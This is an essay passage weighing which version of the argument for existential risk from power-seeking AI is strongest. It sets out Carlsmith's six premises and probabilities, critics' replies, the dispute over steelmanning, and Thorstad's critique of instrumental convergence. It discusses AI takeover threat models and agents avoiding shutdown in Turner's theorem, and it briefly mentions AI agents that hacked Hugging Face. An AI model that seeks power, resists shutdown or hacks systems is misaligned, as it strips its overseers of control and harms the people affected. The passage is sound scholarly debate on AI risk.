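The argument in Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI is a good candidate for the strongest written version. He describes it as one version of a "core argument" behind much of the concern about misaligned AI. He thanks people with very different views, including Yudkowsky, Soares, Christiano and Garfinkel, for their comments. For most of the argument's six premises, he explains why he might be wrong.

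| Premise (all by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises hold | A reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power | 65% | AI may not advance that far in time |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | Collections of specialised systems may do the same work |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Training against visible power-seeking may go a long way |
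| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller failures may warn people first |
| This grows until humans permanently lose power | 40% | People may act in time once they see the damage |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems in control may create a good future |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5.1%. Because the steps are separate, critics can calculate how much each objection would lower the total. If a critic persuaded Carlsmith to lower the third figure from 40% to 10%, his total would fall to about 1.3%. Carlsmith also says he would be much less worried, at least about the next half-century, if he learned that one or more of the premises were false.

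Carlsmith's overall estimate is less precise than it looks. When he tried low and high estimates for the premises, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he has in mind. He also treats the overall estimate as a lower bound, since AI systems could cause a catastrophe even if some of the premises were false.

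The report's age is a bigger problem. Carlsmith finished it in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. When he raised his overall estimate to above 10% in 2022, he didn't update his figures for the six premises, so readers can't tell which ones had gone up. He has since admitted that he wrote too little in the report about the trade-offs an AI would face in deciding whether to try to take power, such as the risk of failing. He tried to cover them better in *Scheming AIs*.

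Newer statements don't clearly replace Carlsmith's six-premise argument. Carlsmith published a shorter version of it as a book chapter in 2025. In a later series of essays, Carlsmith again warns that superintelligent agents could leave humans "sidelined, or dead", but the series is mainly about how to solve the problem. Coxon's and Christiano's warnings from 2026 are too short to set out a full argument. A critic who wants the strongest case as of late 2026 might have to combine Carlsmith's premises with newer evidence. Bouchard could then object that the critic had written a new argument.

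### Who decides which version is strongest?

Soares reviewed Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He found the report clear and "well-reasoned" and agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but thought that figure was "much too low". His own estimate was more than 77%. Another reviewer, the philosopher Christian Tarsney, assigned his own probabilities to the six premises and got 3.5%.

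Some pessimists distrust the method. Yudkowsky warns of a "multiple stage fallacy", in which someone divides a prediction into many steps, allows a little doubt at each one, and multiplies the results into a misleadingly small probability. Ten steps at 90% each give only 35%. Pessimists can add that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. Carlsmith checked for this bias by rewriting his argument with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. The result was again about 5%, but he admits that this doesn't prove much, because he was already used to thinking about the original six premises.

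A pessimist may therefore see the report as a diluted version of the case, while a moderate may think it leaves out the parts that are hardest to defend. They disagree partly about the word "strong", which can mean bold or well supported, and partly about the evidence. If Soares is right that his reasons justify 77%, his argument is not only bold but also better supported than a moderate would accept.

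Neither critics nor proponents can settle alone which version of the argument is strongest. Critics have an incentive to choose one they know how to refute, and proponents to name a different one once a critic has succeeded. Readers can judge the choice more easily if the critic explains why the chosen version is better than its rivals.

### Doubts about steelmanning

If nobody has written down the strongest version, the critic has to build it, and the people whose arguments are being rebuilt may not want that. In *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), Rob Bensinger of MIRI calls steelmanning a "useful niche skill" that doesn't belong in most arguments. He points out that what a person believes is a question of fact. Replacing a mistaken belief with a better one makes it harder to understand the person and to notice the mistake.

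Bensinger is even more critical of "charity" in argument. People use the word for being friendly, for working out what someone meant, and for improving what they said. They can also easily dismiss an objection by calling it uncharitable, without saying what the better interpretation would be.

He quotes two people who dislike having their arguments steelmanned. Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2017 that the improved versions "rarely resemble my actual views". Yudkowsky thought that steelmanning usually produces something weaker than the original, and told people who want to look for better arguments to do so without involving the other person. So Tristan was asking critics to steelman Yudkowsky, who had said years earlier that he didn't want this.

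Bensinger prefers the economist Bryan Caplan's ideological Turing test, which a critic passes by stating an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as the people who hold it. Bensinger cares only about the substance, so the critic doesn't need to imitate their jargon. A critic of Yudkowsky and Soares would have to keep their condition about present techniques and explain, in terms they would accept, why they expect AI to have alien preferences.

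The test is harder than it sounds. Three years after recommending it, Bensinger attributed a policy to MacAskill that MacAskill rejected.

Zack M. Davis argued the opposite of Bensinger's view in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024). Davis is usually much more interested in learning about the world than about other people's beliefs. He couldn't pass an Ideological Turing Test (ITT) for Islam or extrasensory perception, and he doesn't think he needs to before rejecting them. If he made critics pass the test before they criticised him, he would hear about fewer of his own mistakes. He also has a selfish reason to repair a faulty criticism, because the repaired version may expose a real weakness in his ideas. Programmers do something similar when they improve a colleague's suggested change before accepting it.

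One commenter asked how anyone could improve an argument without understanding it first. Another imagined a person with five reasons for a belief, who leaves out one because it seems obvious and two more because the post is already too long. A reader slightly misunderstands the remaining two and tries to improve them, and the result could easily be weaker than what the person had in mind. Davis agreed that people who would do very badly on the test should say they don't understand, but he thought ordinary reading comprehension was usually enough.

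Bensinger's method, the ideological Turing test, is better for finding out what somebody believes. It meets Mill's demand for real believers, since only they can confirm that a summary is right. Davis's method, steelmanning, is better for finding out whether a belief is true. It meets Mill's demand for the most plausible form of an argument, whether or not anyone believes it. A critic who wants to do both should get the believers' version right first, and then say which improvements are the critic's own.

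### How Thorstad chooses his targets

The philosopher David Thorstad mostly avoids building an opponent's case himself. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) takes the six premises from Carlsmith's 2025 chapter, which appeared in a volume Thorstad co-edited. He specifies his changes, which were to label the premises and to state each one without assuming the earlier ones.

He then concentrates on instrumental convergence, the idea that supports Carlsmith's third and fourth premises, and separates three claims that people often run together:

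- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs the claim that AI systems would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, while many statements of instrumental convergence include only the claim that power would help them achieve their goals. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

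For the last claim, Thorstad examines two leading arguments, one informal and one mathematical, which he considers "representative of many, though perhaps not all". The informal argument is that developers will deploy misaligned AIs, which will seek catastrophic amounts of power. He answers that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. The same point counts against Tristan's version, in which any difference from human preferences leads to disaster.

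Thorstad supports this with a small test. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a system can explain why something is wrong and do it anyway. For example, the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face could presumably have explained why hacking was wrong.

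The mathematical argument comes from a 2021 paper in which Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in certain simplified worlds, an agent does best by keeping its options open under most ways of assigning rewards. For example, suppose an agent can choose among three permanent states, one of which is "off". If three different rewards are randomly assigned to those states, "off" gets the largest only a third of the time, so the agent will usually avoid being switched off.

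Thorstad replies by replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large, inescapable network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. Most shuffles now favour Dreamland, so the same reasoning implies that people could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If a clever AI would see little difference between counting sheep and being off, then counting the available states was a poor way to predict its behaviour in the first place. Thorstad adds that training doesn't shuffle values at random. He could rob, blackmail or murder an old lady instead of helping her across the street, but having more bad options doesn't make him more likely to want one.

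This is a serious reply to the theorem, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on the theorem. Carlsmith also needs a weaker claim than Thorstad's last one, which is about what a wide range of agents are likely to do. For a 5% risk, it is enough that some deployed systems might seek that much power. Carlsmith could agree with Thorstad that the leading arguments fail to establish the last claim and still keep his estimate.

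Thorstad has explained some of these choices on an effective altruism forum. He says he leaves probabilities out of his academic papers because he doesn't think the papers give adequate grounds for them. He advises writers to find the most important claims that divide them from their opponents, and not to invent disagreements about elementary mistakes.

He also reports that journals most often reject his critiques because referees or editors think the positions he criticises are too poor to deserve a reply. One editor rejected his paper on the power-seeking theorems and worried that a critique "could lend legitimacy" to them. Soares had praised Carlsmith's report as well reasoned, yet this editor thought even leading arguments for AI risk were too weak to answer. Thorstad also writes for readers outside academia, and according to Bouchard he has been answering Yudkowsky and Soares's book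 in a series of blog posts.
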